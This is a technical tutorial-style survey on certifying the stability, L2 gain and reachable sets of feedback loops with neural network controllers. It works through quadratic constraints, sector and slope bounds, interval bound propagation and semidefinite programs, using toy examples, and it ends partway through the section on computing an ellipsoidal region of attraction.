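# Stability and reachability certificates for feedback loops with neural network controllers

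## What is being certified, and the tools the proofs use

A neural network controller is a neural network that controls a physical system. At every time step, it takes in the system's measured state (such as a pendulum's angle and angular speed) and computes a command for the actuators. The command changes the state, which in turn affects the next command. Engineers train these networks by reinforcement learning, which adjusts the weights by trial and error to increase a reward, or train them to imitate a slower controller. Researchers have tried them on inverted pendulums, quadrotors, vehicle steering and power grids.

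Anyone relying on a feedback loop with a neural network controller needs to know that it is stable, which roughly means that it settles again after a disturbance. Control theorists have been able to prove this for linear systems since Lyapunov, but a trained network contains many nonlinear units, which make the classical proofs hard to apply. One family of methods replaces each nonlinear unit with a quadratic inequality that the unit's input and output always satisfy. A numerical solver then searches for a proof that covers every system obeying those inequalities. If the search succeeds, it yields a certificate, which consists of a few matrices and weights that anyone can check by substituting them back into the inequalities.

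### The loop

The system under control is the plant. In the simplest case it is linear and moves in discrete time steps:

x(k+1) = A x(k) + B u(k)

Here x(k) is the state at step k, u(k) is the command, and A and B are fixed matrices. The controller is a feedforward network u = π(x). Each layer multiplies the previous layer's output by a weight matrix, adds a bias vector, and applies a fixed scalar function, the activation, to every entry. Common activations are tanh and the rectified linear unit (ReLU), max(0, v). The plant and controller together form the closed loop. An equilibrium is a state xₑ that the loop maps to itself, so xₑ = A xₑ + B π(xₑ).

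The toy system x(k+1) = 1.2 x(k) + u(k), with a single-neuron network u = −tanh(x) as its controller, illustrates most of what follows. Without control, the state grows by 20% a step. Near zero, tanh(x) is almost x, so the controller cuts the state to about a fifth at each step. But |u| can never exceed 1, so once |x| passes 5, the controller can't offset the growth of 0.2|x|. The state returns to zero if it starts within roughly ±5 and grows without bound otherwise.

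### Four guarantees

Engineers most often want to know which starting states the loop settles from. An equilibrium xₑ is locally asymptotically stable if trajectories that start close enough to it stay close and converge to it. *Stability Analysis using Quadratic Constraints for Systems with Neural Network Controllers* (Yin, Seiler and Arcak, 2020) defines the region of attraction as the set of all x(0) whose trajectories converge to xₑ. For the toy loop, this is almost exactly the interval from −5 to 5. For realistic loops nobody has a formula for this region, so the aim is to find the largest possible certified region, which is a set that provably lies inside the region of attraction.

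The L2 gain measures how much the loop amplifies disturbances. It is the worst-case ratio of output energy to input energy, where energy means the square root of the summed squares of a signal (or of its integral, in continuous time). Jin and Lavaei (2018), in *Stability-Certified Reinforcement Learning*, call a loop input-output stable when this ratio is finite. Local stability does not guarantee a finite ratio. In the toy loop, a single disturbance of size 6 has finite energy but pushes the state past 5, after which the state grows forever, so the L2 gain is infinite even though the equilibrium is stable.

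Whether a loop meets a deadline or avoids an obstacle depends on where its state can be after t steps. The reachable set at time t is the set of all states the loop can occupy at that time from a given set of starting states X₀. Applying the loop's update rule to this set gives the reachable set at t+1. If the toy loop starts anywhere in [3, 4], one step later it lies in [2.60, 3.81]. *Reach-SDP* (Hu, Fazlyab and colleagues, 2020) addresses the typical task of showing that every trajectory from X₀ is in a goal set at step N and avoids the forbidden sets on the way. The exact reachable sets are generally intractable to compute for a loop with a neural network in it, so the method computes larger sets that contain them. If the larger set misses the obstacle, so does the exact one, but if it overlaps the obstacle, the exact set may or may not. The guarantee does not cover anything after step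 N.

All this supposes a known place to settle or a known place to start. Biases in the network and outside disturbances can move the equilibrium or abolish it. A constant push of 0.1 per step shifts the toy loop's resting point from 0 to about 0.13, and a constant push of 1 leaves no stable resting point at all. Incremental stability avoids the problem by comparing trajectories with each other: any two trajectories under the same external input approach one another. Wang, Seiler and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Incremental Robustness Analysis of Neural Network Feedback Systems*, pair this with an incremental L2 gain. For inputs d and d′ with outputs e and e′, the loop has incremental gain at most √γ if, up to every time K,

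Σ‖e(k) − e′(k)‖² ≤ γ Σ‖d(k) − d′(k)‖² + χ(x₀, x₀′)

where χ accounts for the two starting states and vanishes when they coincide. The bound limits how far a small change of input can change the output, whatever the operating point. It is tempting to read convergence of all pairs as convergence to one common point. Wang and colleagues give a counterexample, and they recover the stronger conclusion only by assuming that at least one trajectory converges.

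### Why simulation proves none of these

Simulating the loop from many starting states cannot prove stability, because it leaves the rest of the state space unexamined, although a single diverging trajectory is enough to disprove it. Simulation is similarly limited for the other guarantees. A simulated disturbance gives only a lower bound on the L2 gain, and a simulated trajectory gives only one point in each reachable set.

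Simulations also cover only a finite number of steps, so they can miss later divergence. When the toy loop starts at x = 5, just outside the region of attraction, the state is 5.02 after 20 steps and appears to have settled, but after 60 steps it is past 30.

Denser sampling can still miss a hidden attractor, a lasting motion that no trajectory starting near an equilibrium leads to. Kuznetsov (2015), in *Hidden attractors in fundamental problems and engineering models*, surveys systems with such attractors and reports no standard way of predicting whether one exists. *Differences and similarities in the analysis of Lorenz, Chen, and Lu systems* (2014) points out that random starting points are not guaranteed to find one either, because the set of states that lead to it may be tiny, especially in many dimensions. Andrievsky, Kudryashova and colleagues (2017), in *Hidden attractors in aircraft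 control systems with saturated inputs*, located a hidden oscillation in a model of an angle-of-attack control loop whose elevator could move no faster than 10 degrees per second. They call simple computer modelling of such loops "an unreliable tool", and found the oscillation by tracking one from a simplified system, in small steps, to the real one.

The numerical solver can also produce misleading results. Bianchi, Kuznetsov and colleagues (2015), in *Limitations of PLL simulation*, simulated a phase-locked loop, a circuit that synchronizes an oscillator with a reference signal. The simulated circuit locked at the software's default tolerance but oscillated and never locked at a relative tolerance of 0.001. A stable and an unstable periodic trajectory lay so close together that a coarse time step could jump over both. A plant that is discrete from the outset has no such integration error,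 but most plants are discretized versions of continuous physics and still carry this risk.

Checking linear approximations is not always enough to prove that a nonlinear loop is stable. The discrete-time Kalman conjecture concerned loops with one scalar nonlinearity whose slope stays between 0 and k. It held that such a loop must be stable if it is stable whenever a straight line with slope in that range replaces the nonlinearity. The conjecture is false, and *Construction of Periodic Counterexamples to the Discrete-Time Kalman Conjecture* (Seiler and Carrasco, 2020) gives a method for finding nonlinearities that keep such a loop cycling forever. The method yielded counterexamples for all six plants in an earlier collection. None of these loops contained a neural network, but the resulting nonlinearities are piecewise linear, and a ReLU network with one hidden layer can reproduce any such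 function exactly, so the same failure can occur with neural controllers.

### The tools

A Lyapunov function plays the role that energy plays for a pendulum with friction. It is positive everywhere except at the equilibrium, and it decreases along every trajectory. The usual choice is quadratic,

V(x) = (x − xₑ)ᵀ P (x − xₑ)

with P a positive definite matrix, which means that V is positive for every x other than xₑ. The states with V(x) ≤ 1 form an ellipsoid around xₑ. If V decreases at every step taken from inside the ellipsoid, no trajectory can leave it and all of them converge to its centre, so the ellipsoid is a certified region. In the toy loop V = x²/16 gives the interval [−4, 4].

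For a linear loop x(k+1) = T x(k) with its equilibrium at zero, V decreases exactly when the matrix TᵀPT − P is negative definite. This condition is a linear matrix inequality (LMI) because the unknown P enters it linearly. Lessard, Recht and Packard (2014), in *Analysis and Design of Optimization Algorithms via Integral Quadratic Constraints*, recall that a suitable P exists if and only if every eigenvalue of T is smaller than 1 in magnitude, so the test can certify every stable linear loop. A semidefinite program (SDP) minimizes a linear objective subject to LMIs. The problem is convex, so any local optimum is also global. Yin and colleagues, for instance, minimize the trace of P, which tends to make the ellipsoid large. Small SDPs can be solved quickly. Lessard and colleagues solve their typical ones in under 10 milliseconds on a laptop.

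The network is the part that is not linear. A quadratic constraint (QC) is a quadratic inequality that a component's input and output satisfy at every instant. Write w = tanh(x) in the toy loop. While |x| ≤ 4, the graph of tanh lies between the lines 0.24x and x (a sector bound), and therefore

(w − 0.24x)(x − w) ≥ 0

The analysis now replaces tanh with the inequality. Whatever holds for all pairs (x, w) that satisfy the inequality holds for tanh. This makes the analysis conservative, because the proof must also cover the many other functions that satisfy the same inequality.

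The S-procedure is the step that brings the constraint into the decrease condition. With V = p x², one step of the toy loop changes V by

p(1.2x − w)² − p x² = p(0.44x² − 2.4xw + w²)

This is positive when w = 0, as it should be, because the plant without control is unstable. But the change only has to be negative for pairs that satisfy the QC. So add the QC with a weight λ ≥ 0, the multiplier, and ask for the sum to be negative for every nonzero pair. With p = 1 and λ = 2 the sum is

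−0.04x² + 0.08xw − w² = −(w − 0.04x)² − 0.0384x²

which is plainly negative. The added term is never negative for the true w, so the change in V on its own must be negative too. Hence |x| shrinks, the state stays in [−4, 4], and the QC is still valid at the next step. That completes the proof for the whole interval. Both p and λ enter linearly, so the search for them is again an LMI. If the solver finds no multiplier, that does not show the loop to be unstable.

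Larger loops work the same way, with one multiplier per neuron. The network that Yin and colleagues trained for an inverted pendulum has two hidden layers of 32 neurons each, so it needs 64 multipliers. For incremental guarantees, the inequality applies to the difference between two inputs and the difference between the corresponding outputs. *Controller Design for Bilinear Neural Feedback Loops* (2025) presents both this incremental QC and the ordinary one.

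Some components have memory, and no inequality at a single instant describes them well. One example is a one-step delay, q(k) = p(k−1), starting from rest. At one instant q can be large while p is zero, but the sum of p² − q² from the start to any step N equals p(N)², which is never negative. This bound on the sum is an integral quadratic constraint (IQC), a quadratic inequality on inputs and outputs that holds for a sum over time, usually after the signals have passed through a linear filter. An ordinary QC is the special case in which every term of the sum is non-negative.

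A hard IQC must hold for the sum up to every finite time N, while a soft IQC need only hold for the infinite sum, over signals of finite energy. For the delay, the reversed expression q² − p² sums to −p(N)² at step N, which violates the hard constraint. But this sum tends to zero for a signal of finite energy, so the soft constraint holds. *Multi-objective robust controller synthesis with integral quadratic constraints in discrete-time* (2025) notes that every hard IQC implies a soft one, but the converse generally fails.

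The distinction matters because a Lyapunov proof sums the decrease of V up to a finite time, and a soft constraint does not bound that partial sum. The standard libraries of IQCs are usually in the frequency domain, which corresponds to the soft form, according to *Reachability Analysis Using Dissipation Inequalities For Uncertain Nonlinear Systems* (2018). One remedy, from *Stability analysis by dynamic dissipation inequalities* (2018), is to add a term in the filter's final state that makes up the shortfall at finite times. *An Overview of Integral Quadratic Constraints for Delayed Nonlinear and Parameter-Varying Systems* (2015) warns that hardness depends on the choice of filter and matrix and is not inherent in the frequency-domain constraint.

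### Which computation for which problem

The choice of method often depends on problem size. The full SDP represents every neuron, so it grows with the total number of neurons. The small-gain test requires only that the product of the gains around the loop stay below one. It does not grow with the network's depth, but it discards most of what is known about how the plant and network interact. As an intermediate option, Wang and colleagues provide control-analysis LMIs whose size depends only on the widths of the last two layers. Two other recent papers extend the range of problems. Vahedi Noori, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Integral Quadratic Constraints for Repeated ReLU*, treat recurrent networks, which have internal memory. *Learning Neural Network Controllers with Certified Robust Performance via Adversarial Training* (2026) trains the controller together with a certificate of robust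 dissipativity, an energy inequality that includes L2 gain bounds as a special case. It uses QCs and leaves IQCs to future work.

| Known about plant and network | Guarantee wanted | Computation | Source |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Linear plant, fixed weights | Local stability and a certified region | SDP over P and one multiplier per neuron | Yin and colleagues |
| Linear plant plus saturation, delay or unmodelled dynamics; fixed weights | A certified region valid for every allowed uncertainty | SDP enlarged by the IQC filters | Yin and colleagues |
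| Linear plant, possibly time-varying; fixed ReLU network; a set of starting states | Bound on reachable states over N steps | One SDP per step | Hu and colleagues |
| Plant with a stable linear part; weights unknown or still changing, but bounds on the policy's partial derivatives | Finite L2 gain | SDP feasibility test on those bounds | Jin and Lavaei |
| Linear plant, possibly with uncertainty; deep network; equilibrium shifted or missing | Incremental convergence and incremental L2 gain | Reduced SDP, or the small-gain test if only a Lipschitz constant is available | Wang and colleagues |
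| Recurrent ReLU network | Stability and L2 gain | LMI test with dynamic IQCs | Vahedi Noori and colleagues |
| Controller not yet trained | Robust dissipativity | Joint training of controller and certificate | *Learning Neural Network Controllers with Certified Robust Performance via Adversarial Training* |

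## Bounding the activation functions in the loop

The stability proof for the toy loop replaced a single tanh with an inequality, but a trained controller has dozens, many of which take other neurons' outputs as inputs. To prepare such a loop for a solver, the analyst moves every activation into one block, leaves only linear operations outside it, and works out how tightly an inequality can bound each activation. Tightness matters because, with the loosest standard inequality for tanh, the stability test fails for every plant that is unstable without control.

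### One matrix for the linear part

Layer i of the network computes vⁱ = Wⁱwⁱ⁻¹ + bⁱ and then wⁱ = φ(vⁱ), starting from w⁰ = x. Only the step from v to w is nonlinear. Yin and colleagues stack the activation inputs of all layers into one vector v and the outputs into one vector w, and put every weight and bias into one matrix N:

(u, v) = N (x, w, 1)

w = φ(v)

For a network with two hidden layers, N consists of these blocks:

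| | x | w¹ | w² | 1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| u | 0 | 0 | W³ | b³ |
| v¹ | W¹ | 0 | 0 | b¹ |
| v² | 0 | W² | 0 | b² |

The constant 1 at the end of the input vector carries the biases. The function φ now acts on each entry of v separately, so the pendulum network of the previous section becomes 64 unconnected copies of tanh, and N holds all the connections between them. The certificates use four blocks of N. N_ux and N_uw describe how the command depends on the state and on the activation outputs, and N_vx and N_vw describe how the activation inputs depend on them. *Stability-Constrained Imitation Learning for Performance-Guaranteed Neural Feedback Frequency Control in Microgrids* (2026) still uses the same blocks in a design for power grids.

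A small example will serve for the rest of this section. Take the toy plant x(k+1) = 1.2x(k) + u(k) and give it a controller with two layers of two tanh neurons:

v₁ = x

v₂ = 0.5x

v₃ = w₁ − w₂ + 0.2

v₄ = w₁ + w₂

u = w₃ − w₄ − 0.197

Its matrix N is

| | x | w₁ | w₂ | w₃ | w₄ | 1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| u | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | −1 | −0.197 |
| v₁ | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| v₂ | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
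| v₃ | 0 | 1 | −1 | 0 | 0 | 0.2 |
| v₄ | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

This loop has an equilibrium at x = 0, because the output bias cancels tanh(0.2) = 0.197. The activation inputs there are vₑ = (0, 0, 0.2, 0). In general, one finds xₑ and then evaluates the network there to get vₑ and wₑ = φ(vₑ). Without the output bias, the loop would settle at x = 0.26, with vₑ = (0.26, 0.13, 0.33, 0.38).

Non-zero equilibria cost little extra work. Write Δx = x − xₑ, and likewise for the other signals. Subtracting the equilibrium equations from the network equations gives

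Δu = N_ux Δx + N_uw Δw

Δv = N_vx Δx + N_vw Δw

and the column of biases has cancelled. The biases now matter only through vₑ, that is, through where on the graph of tanh each neuron sits when the loop is at rest. Yin and colleagues avoided even this for their pendulum network by holding all its biases at zero during training, which keeps the equilibrium at the origin.

Some controllers measure only part of the state, such as a pendulum's angle but not its speed. The command is then u = π(Cx) for a fixed measurement matrix C, and the only change is that W¹C replaces W¹ in N.

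A saturating actuator can be treated as one more activation function. Let sat(u) equal u when |u| ≤ u_max, and otherwise equal u_max with the sign of u. In the example, the network's output becomes the input of a fifth "neuron", v₅ = w₃ − w₄ − 0.197, whose activation is sat instead of tanh, and the plant receives u = w₅. N gains a row and a column, and sat needs its own inequality, but the rest of the analysis stays the same.

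### Sector bounds

Fazlyab, Morari and Pappas (2019), in *Safety Verification and Robustness Analysis of Neural Networks via Quadratic Constraints*, developed quadratic constraints for activation functions in order to bound the outputs of a network that stands alone, with no plant attached. Their constraints express properties such as monotonicity, bounded slope and bounded values. For loops, the basic one is the sector bound. A function φ lies in the global sector [α, β] if

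(φ(v) − αv)(βv − φ(v)) ≥ 0 for every v.

The product is non-negative exactly when φ(v) lies between αv and βv. Both tanh and ReLU lie in the global sector [0, 1].

That bound is valid but very weak. Since α = 0, around any equilibrium it permits Δw = 0 for all neurons at once, whatever their inputs, which describes a network frozen at its equilibrium output. The certificate must cover this frozen network too, and with it the plant can return to equilibrium only through its own dynamics. If the plant is unstable without control, as the toy plant is, the test with global sectors therefore fails for every choice of multipliers, however good the controller is. *Aperiodic-sampled neural network controllers with closed-loop stability verifications (extended version)* (2025) likewise calls the global bounds too conservative and switches to local ones.

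A local sector requires the same inequality only for inputs in a stated interval, v̲ ≤ v ≤ v̄. For tanh on [−v̄, v̄], the upper limit is β = 1, the slope at zero, and the lower limit is α = tanh(v̄)/v̄, the slope of the line from the origin to the curve at v = v̄. Because α is positive, the local sector excludes the frozen network. But the inequality holds only while the neuron's input stays in its interval, so the certificate must also prove that it stays there. The condition that ensures this is part of the computation of the certified region.

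If a neuron rests at vₑ ≠ 0, the two lines must pass through the point (vₑ, φ(vₑ)) instead of the origin. Yin and colleagues call this an offset local sector:

(Δw − αΔv)(βΔv − Δw) ≥ 0 for v̲ ≤ v ≤ v̄

with Δv = v − vₑ and Δw = φ(v) − φ(vₑ). For tanh, β = 1 is still valid, though no longer the tightest choice. For α one draws the two chords from (vₑ, φ(vₑ)) to the ends of the curve and takes the smaller slope.

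The same method gives a local sector for the saturation function. If the network's command never exceeds ū, and ū is greater than u_max, then sat lies in the sector [u_max/ū, 1]. If ū is below u_max, the actuator never saturates and the sector shrinks to [1, 1], so sat(u) = u.

### Slope bounds

A sector bound compares each point of the graph with one reference point. A slope bound compares every pair of points. The function φ has slope bounds [m, L] on an interval if

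m ≤ (φ(a) − φ(b)) / (a − b) ≤ L

for all a ≠ b in the interval. As a quadratic constraint, this is the offset sector inequality with m and L in place of α and β, and with Δv and Δw now meaning the differences between any two points. For a differentiable activation the limits are the smallest and largest derivative on the interval, and *Certifying Incremental Quadratic Constraints for Neural Networks via Convex Optimization* (2020) builds its local constraints from them.

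The derivative of tanh is 1 − tanh²(v), which is largest at zero and decreases on both sides. On an interval symmetric about zero, m is therefore the derivative at either endpoint, and L = 1.

| Inputs to tanh | Sector around zero | Slope range |
| --- | --- | --- |
| any | [0, 1] | [0, 1] |
| within 2 of zero | [0.482, 1] | [0.071, 1] |
| within 1 of zero | [0.762, 1] | [0.420, 1] |
| within 0.5 of zero | [0.924, 1] | [0.786, 1] |
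| within 0.1 of zero | [0.997, 1] | [0.990, 1] |

On every bounded interval in the table, the sector is narrower than the slope range, because a chord from the origin has the average slope over the interval it spans, while the slope range must include the smallest slope, at the end of the interval. With unrestricted inputs, the two are the same. Yin and colleagues restrict the first-layer inputs of their pendulum network to within 0.1 of zero, where tanh is nearly linear.

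Yin and colleagues also keep L = 1 for every interval. This bound is always valid, but it is looser than necessary when a bias keeps a neuron's input away from zero. For inputs between 1 and 2, the derivative of tanh stays within [0.071, 0.420], so L = 0.420 would suffice.

Some controllers must hold the plant at many set-points, and vₑ changes with each one. *Offset-free setpoint tracking using neural network controllers* (2020) bounds the slope around each neuron's steady-state input between 0 and 1 for every set-point. But a lower limit of 0 again admits the frozen network, so on their own these limits can certify only loops that would remain stable with the network's output held constant.

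### Carrying an interval through the network

Local bounds need an interval for every neuron. Only the inputs to the first layer depend directly on the state, so the usual method, interval bound propagation, fixes an interval there and computes all the others from it, one layer at a time.

Suppose the outputs of one layer lie between w̲ and w̄, entry by entry. Their centre is c = (w̄ + w̲)/2 and their radius is r = (w̄ − w̲)/2. The inputs of the next layer, v = Ww + b, then have

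centre Wc + b, radius |W| r

where |W| is W with every entry replaced by its absolute value. The absolute values arise because the worst case pushes each w to whichever end of its interval increases v the most. Passing the result through the activation is simpler still. Since tanh and ReLU never decrease, the ends of the input interval map to the ends of the output interval. Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018), in *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models*, put the total cost at about two forward passes through the network.

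Suppose the state of the four-neuron example lies in [−1, 1]. The inputs to the first layer are then v₁ in [−1, 1] and v₂ in [−0.5, 0.5], and applying tanh gives w₁ in [−0.762, 0.762] and w₂ in [−0.462, 0.462]. The interval for v₃ = w₁ − w₂ + 0.2 has centre 0.2 and radius 0.762 + 0.462 = 1.224, and the interval for v₄ = w₁ + w₂ has centre 0 and the same radius. Applying tanh again gives w₃ in [−0.771, 0.890] and w₄ in [−0.841, 0.841]. The interval for the command u = w₃ − w₄ − 0.197 therefore has centre −0.138 and radius 1.672.

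| Quantity | Computed interval | True range for x in [−1, 1] |
| --- | --- | --- |
| v₁ | [−1, 1] | [−1, 1] |
| v₂ | [−0.5, 0.5] | [−0.5, 0.5] |
| v₃ | [−1.02, 1.42] | [−0.10, 0.50] |
| v₄ | [−1.22, 1.22] | [−1.22, 1.22] |
| u | [−1.81, 1.53] | [−0.58, 0.54] |

The interval for v₃ is four times too wide. Both w₁ and w₂ rise and fall with x, so their difference stays small. The method treats them as independent, so it combines the largest w₁ with the smallest w₂, which no single x produces. The interval for v₄ is exact because v₄ is a sum, and w₁ and w₂ are largest at the same x and smallest at the same x.

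The excess width of the computed intervals makes the sectors wider. Around its equilibrium input of 0.2, the third neuron has the local sector [0.566, 1] on the computed interval but would have [0.883, 1] on the true range. The effect on the saturation is larger. With an actuator limit of u_max = 1, the true command never reaches the limit, so the analysis could omit sat. But the computed bound on the command is 1.81, which gives sat the sector [0.55, 1], so the certificate must also cover an actuator that delivers little more than half of the commanded input.

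The starting interval also matters a little. *Imitation Learning with Safety and L2 Stability Certificates for Boundary Control* (2025) starts from a box of states, as the example does. Yin and colleagues start from a box of first-layer inputs, and in their examples they give every neuron in that layer the same half-width. A half-width of 1 would let v₂ range over [−1, 1] as well, which would increase the radius of v₃ from 1.224 to 1.523.

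Converting the intervals into sectors can introduce an error. *Delay Independent Safe Control with Neural Networks* (2025), which propagates intervals in the same way, gives tanh(v̲)/v̲ as the slope of the upper line through the origin. This is correct for an interval on one side of zero, such as [1, 2], where the slope is 0.762. An interval with zero in its interior needs an upper slope of 1, because tanh(v) is almost equal to v near zero.

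### Why depth makes the intervals looser

Interval bound propagation encloses each layer's outputs in a box with sides parallel to the axes, then passes the whole box to the next layer, including corners that no input reaches. Suppose each layer only rotates a pair of numbers by 45 degrees, with no activation. A square of radius 1 becomes a diamond, whose smallest enclosing box has radius √2. The next layer rotates that box, and the new enclosing box has radius 2. After eight layers the rotations total 360 degrees, so the true set is the original square again, but the computed box has radius 16. *Make Interval Bound Propagation great again* (2024) calls this the wrapping effect and proves that the computed bounds grow exponentially with depth compared with the best possible ones, even in linear networks whose layers only rotate or reflect.

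*Understanding Certified Training with Interval Bound Propagation* (Mao, Müller and colleagues, 2023) gives a formula for this loss of precision. For a purely linear network, the smallest possible box has a radius proportional to |W² W¹|, while the layer-by-layer box has a radius proportional to |W²| |W¹|. Taking absolute values before multiplying prevents terms of opposite sign from cancelling. In the four-neuron example without its tanh functions, v₃ would be x − 0.5x + 0.2, with a true radius of 0.5 and a layer-by-layer radius of 1.5.

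For two linear layers with random Gaussian weights, Mao and colleagues derive the ratio of the expected true radius to the expected computed one, which shrinks like one over the square root of the width between the layers. Their formula gives about 0.22 for a width of 32, as in the pendulum network, and 0.056 for 500. With four layers of width 32, the ratio is at most 0.22², or about 0.05. The bounds can be looser still for trained networks. In a four-layer image classifier with standard adversarial training, the ratio was 0.001. Training on the interval bounds themselves raised the ratio to 0.803 but lowered accuracy from 81.2% to 63.0%. A controller with a handful of inputs and two hidden layers is a much milder case than an image classifier, so these figures are a better guide to the direction of the effect than to its size.

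Tanh networks also have a limit on neuron inputs that linear and ReLU networks lack. Every tanh output lies in [−1, 1], so a neuron's computed input can never exceed the sum of its incoming weights' absolute values, plus the bias. A wide input interval still loosens the local sector, whose lower limit is close to 1/R when the interval has a large half-width R. A neuron that takes 32 inputs through weights of size 0.5 could reach R = 16, and its local sector would start at 0.06, hardly better than the global one.

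### One inequality for all the neurons

With an interval and a local sector for each neuron, the constraint for the whole activation block is a weighted sum:

Σᵢ λᵢ (Δwᵢ − αᵢΔvᵢ)(βᵢΔvᵢ − Δwᵢ) ≥ 0, with every λᵢ ≥ 0

Each term is non-negative, so the sum is as well. A separate multiplier λᵢ for each neuron lets the proof use every individual inequality. If the multipliers were all equal, the proof would have to cover every combination of signals in which one neuron violates its sector bound and another compensates.

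For the four-neuron example with x in [−1, 1], the constraint reads

λ₁(w₁ − 0.762x)(x − w₁) + λ₂(w₂ − 0.462x)(0.5x − w₂) + λ₃(Δw₃ − 0.566Δv₃)(Δv₃ − Δw₃) + λ₄(w₄ − 0.687v₄)(v₄ − w₄) ≥ 0

with Δw₃ = w₃ − 0.197. Here N does its work. Its rows give Δv₃ = w₁ − w₂ and v₄ = w₁ + w₂, so the whole left side is a quadratic function of x and the four activation outputs. The plant's next state is a linear function of the same five quantities. The decrease of V and the constraint on the network therefore add up in a single matrix, which is what a linear matrix inequality needs.

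In matrix form, with diag(α) denoting the diagonal matrix of the αᵢ, the constraint is

(Δv, Δw)ᵀ Ψᵀ M(λ) Ψ (Δv, Δw) ≥ 0

where Ψ has the block rows [diag(β), −I] and [−diag(α), I], and M(λ) has zeros in its diagonal blocks and diag(λ) in the other two. Multiplying this out gives twice the sum above, and the factor of two is harmless because the λᵢ are free.

The sum treats each neuron separately. It does not use the fact that all the neurons apply the same function, so it would also hold if each neuron had a different activation inside its sector. Richer multipliers that couple the neurons use some of this information and are one remedy for a failed test.

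### Linking one time step to the next

The sector constraint also applies to each time step separately, so it allows a neuron's activation function to change over time, as long as the graph stays between the two lines. Lessard and colleagues state this explicitly in their version for optimization algorithms, where the constraint remains valid if a different function acts at every step. A real neuron, however, applies the same function at every step, so equal inputs at two steps give equal outputs, and if the input changes a little, the slope bounds limit how much the output can change.

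The off-by-one IQC captures this. For one neuron with slope bounds [m, L], and with Δvₜ and Δwₜ as its deviations from equilibrium at step t, it states that

(Δw₀ − mΔv₀)(LΔv₀ − Δw₀) + Σₜ (Δwₜ − mΔvₜ)(L(Δvₜ − Δvₜ₋₁) − (Δwₜ − Δwₜ₋₁)) ≥ 0

where the sum runs from t = 1 to any final step k. This is a hard IQC, so single terms may be negative but the running total may not.

Suppose a neuron's input is 1 at two successive steps, and its output is 0.762 at the first and 1 at the second. No fixed function can give two outputs for the same input, yet both input-output pairs satisfy the local sector [0.762, 1]. With m = 0.420 and L = 1, the first term of the off-by-one inequality is 0.342 × 0.238 = 0.081, and the second is 0.580 × (0 − 0.238) = −0.138. Their sum is −0.057, so the IQC excludes the sequence. It does not exclude every impossible sequence. If the output were 1 and then 0.762, the sum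 would be 0 + 0.081 and the sequence would pass, although a return to 1 at the third step would violate the inequality.

The proof works by bounding each term with a difference that telescopes. Let g(v) be the area between the curve φ(s) − φ(vₑ) and the line m(s − vₑ), taken from s = vₑ to s = v, and define

qₜ = (L − m) g(vₜ) − ½(Δwₜ − mΔvₜ)²

The slope bounds guarantee that qₜ is never negative, that the first term is at least q₀, and that the term for step t is at least qₜ − qₜ₋₁. The terms therefore sum to at least qₖ, which is non-negative. Lessard and colleagues proved this for gradients of convex functions, and the result applies here because a nondecreasing activation is the derivative of a convex function, its integral. They also show that comparing step t with step t − j, for any fixed j, gives a valid inequality, and that weighted averages of these inequalities are valid too. The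 full collection is called the Zames–Falb family, and the off-by-one IQC is its simplest dynamic member.

Evaluating the sum requires values from the previous step, so the filter stores the number Δw − LΔv for each neuron and outputs it one step later. Each stored number is an additional state of the loop, and the Lyapunov matrix P needs a row and column for it. For a plant with two states and a network with 64 neurons, P grows from 2 × 2 to 66 × 66, and its number of unknowns from 3 to 2,211, which makes the computation longer. Yin and colleagues accept the longer computation for a vehicle-steering controller, where the additional constraint gave a larger certified region.

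### Exact constraints for ReLU

ReLU has a description that no smooth activation can match. The equation y = max(x, 0), with x as the neuron's input and y as its output, holds exactly when

y ≥ 0, y ≥ x, y(y − x) = 0.

*Semidefinite relaxations for certifying robustness to adversarial examples* (2018) describes ReLU exactly with the equation y(x − y) = 0 and the inequalities y ≥ 0 and y ≥ x. The equation leaves two candidates, y = 0 and y = x, and the inequalities pick the larger one. For x = 2 they exclude 0, and for x = −2 they exclude −2. The global sector [0, 1] requires only y(x − y) ≥ 0, which admits every y between 0 and x. Because this product is zero for ReLU, its multiplier can have either sign, which Hu and colleagues use in their reachability test. The semidefinite program built on these constraints is still conservative, because a weighted sum of exact constraints is weaker than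 the constraints imposed individually.

These extra facts matter more for ReLU than for tanh, because local sectors often fail to help. When a ReLU neuron rests at vₑ = 0, its graph has slope 0 on one side and slope 1 on the other, so the sector is [0, 1] on every interval around zero, however short. Every neuron in a ReLU network without biases is in this position when the network rests at the origin. A bias that moves the neuron off the kink can narrow the sector. With vₑ = 0.5 and inputs between −1 and 2, for example, the offset sector is [0.333, 1]. If interval propagation shows that the input stays above zero, the neuron is simply y = x, and if it stays below zero, y = 0, so in both cases the neuron no longer adds conservatism.

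ReLU also gives an exact form of actuator saturation. Hu and colleagues write the limits u̲ ≤ u ≤ ū as two more layers:

z = max(π(x) − u̲, 0) + u̲

u = −max(ū − z, 0) + ū

For limits of ±1 and a requested command of 1.5, z is 1.5 and u is 1. Each command channel requires two additional neurons, and the analysis then has to handle only one kind of activation.

Some valid inequalities do not help to prove convergence. *Bounding the difference between model predictive control and neural networks* (2022) lists several further properties that fit the same framework, including bounded outputs. For tanh, this property is (1 − w)(1 + w) ≥ 0, and the left side equals 1 at an equilibrium with w = 0. The decrease condition must hold right up to the equilibrium, where V no longer changes. Adding any positive multiple of 1 there would violate it, so the solver must set that multiplier to zero. The linear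 constraints y ≥ 0 and y ≥ x cause a similar problem for a ReLU neuron at rest at zero, because a linear term outweighs every quadratic one close to the equilibrium. They become useful in a stability test only when multiplied in pairs, which gives non-negative quadratic terms. A reachability test can use both the tanh bound and the linear constraints directly, because it starts from a set of some size and has constant terms of its own.

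## Computing an ellipsoid inside the region of attraction

With local sector bounds, a certificate must prove that V decreases at every step taken from inside the ellipsoid and that no state inside it drives a neuron out of its interval. Yin and colleagues write each requirement as an LMI and solve a single SDP for a matrix P that satisfies both. Their first theorem assumes a linear plant with exactly known matrices A and B. Their second uses IQCs to extend the result to uncertain plants.

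### The two matrix inequalities

The solver chooses the Lyapunov matrix P and the vector λ, which contains one multiplier per neuron. The plant, the network and the sector limits are fixed beforehand.

Every signal in the loop is a linear function of the deviations Δx and Δw from equilibrium. Two matrices extract the signals that the proof needs:

(Δx, Δu) = R_V (Δx, Δw)

(Δv, Δw) = R_φ (Δx, Δw)

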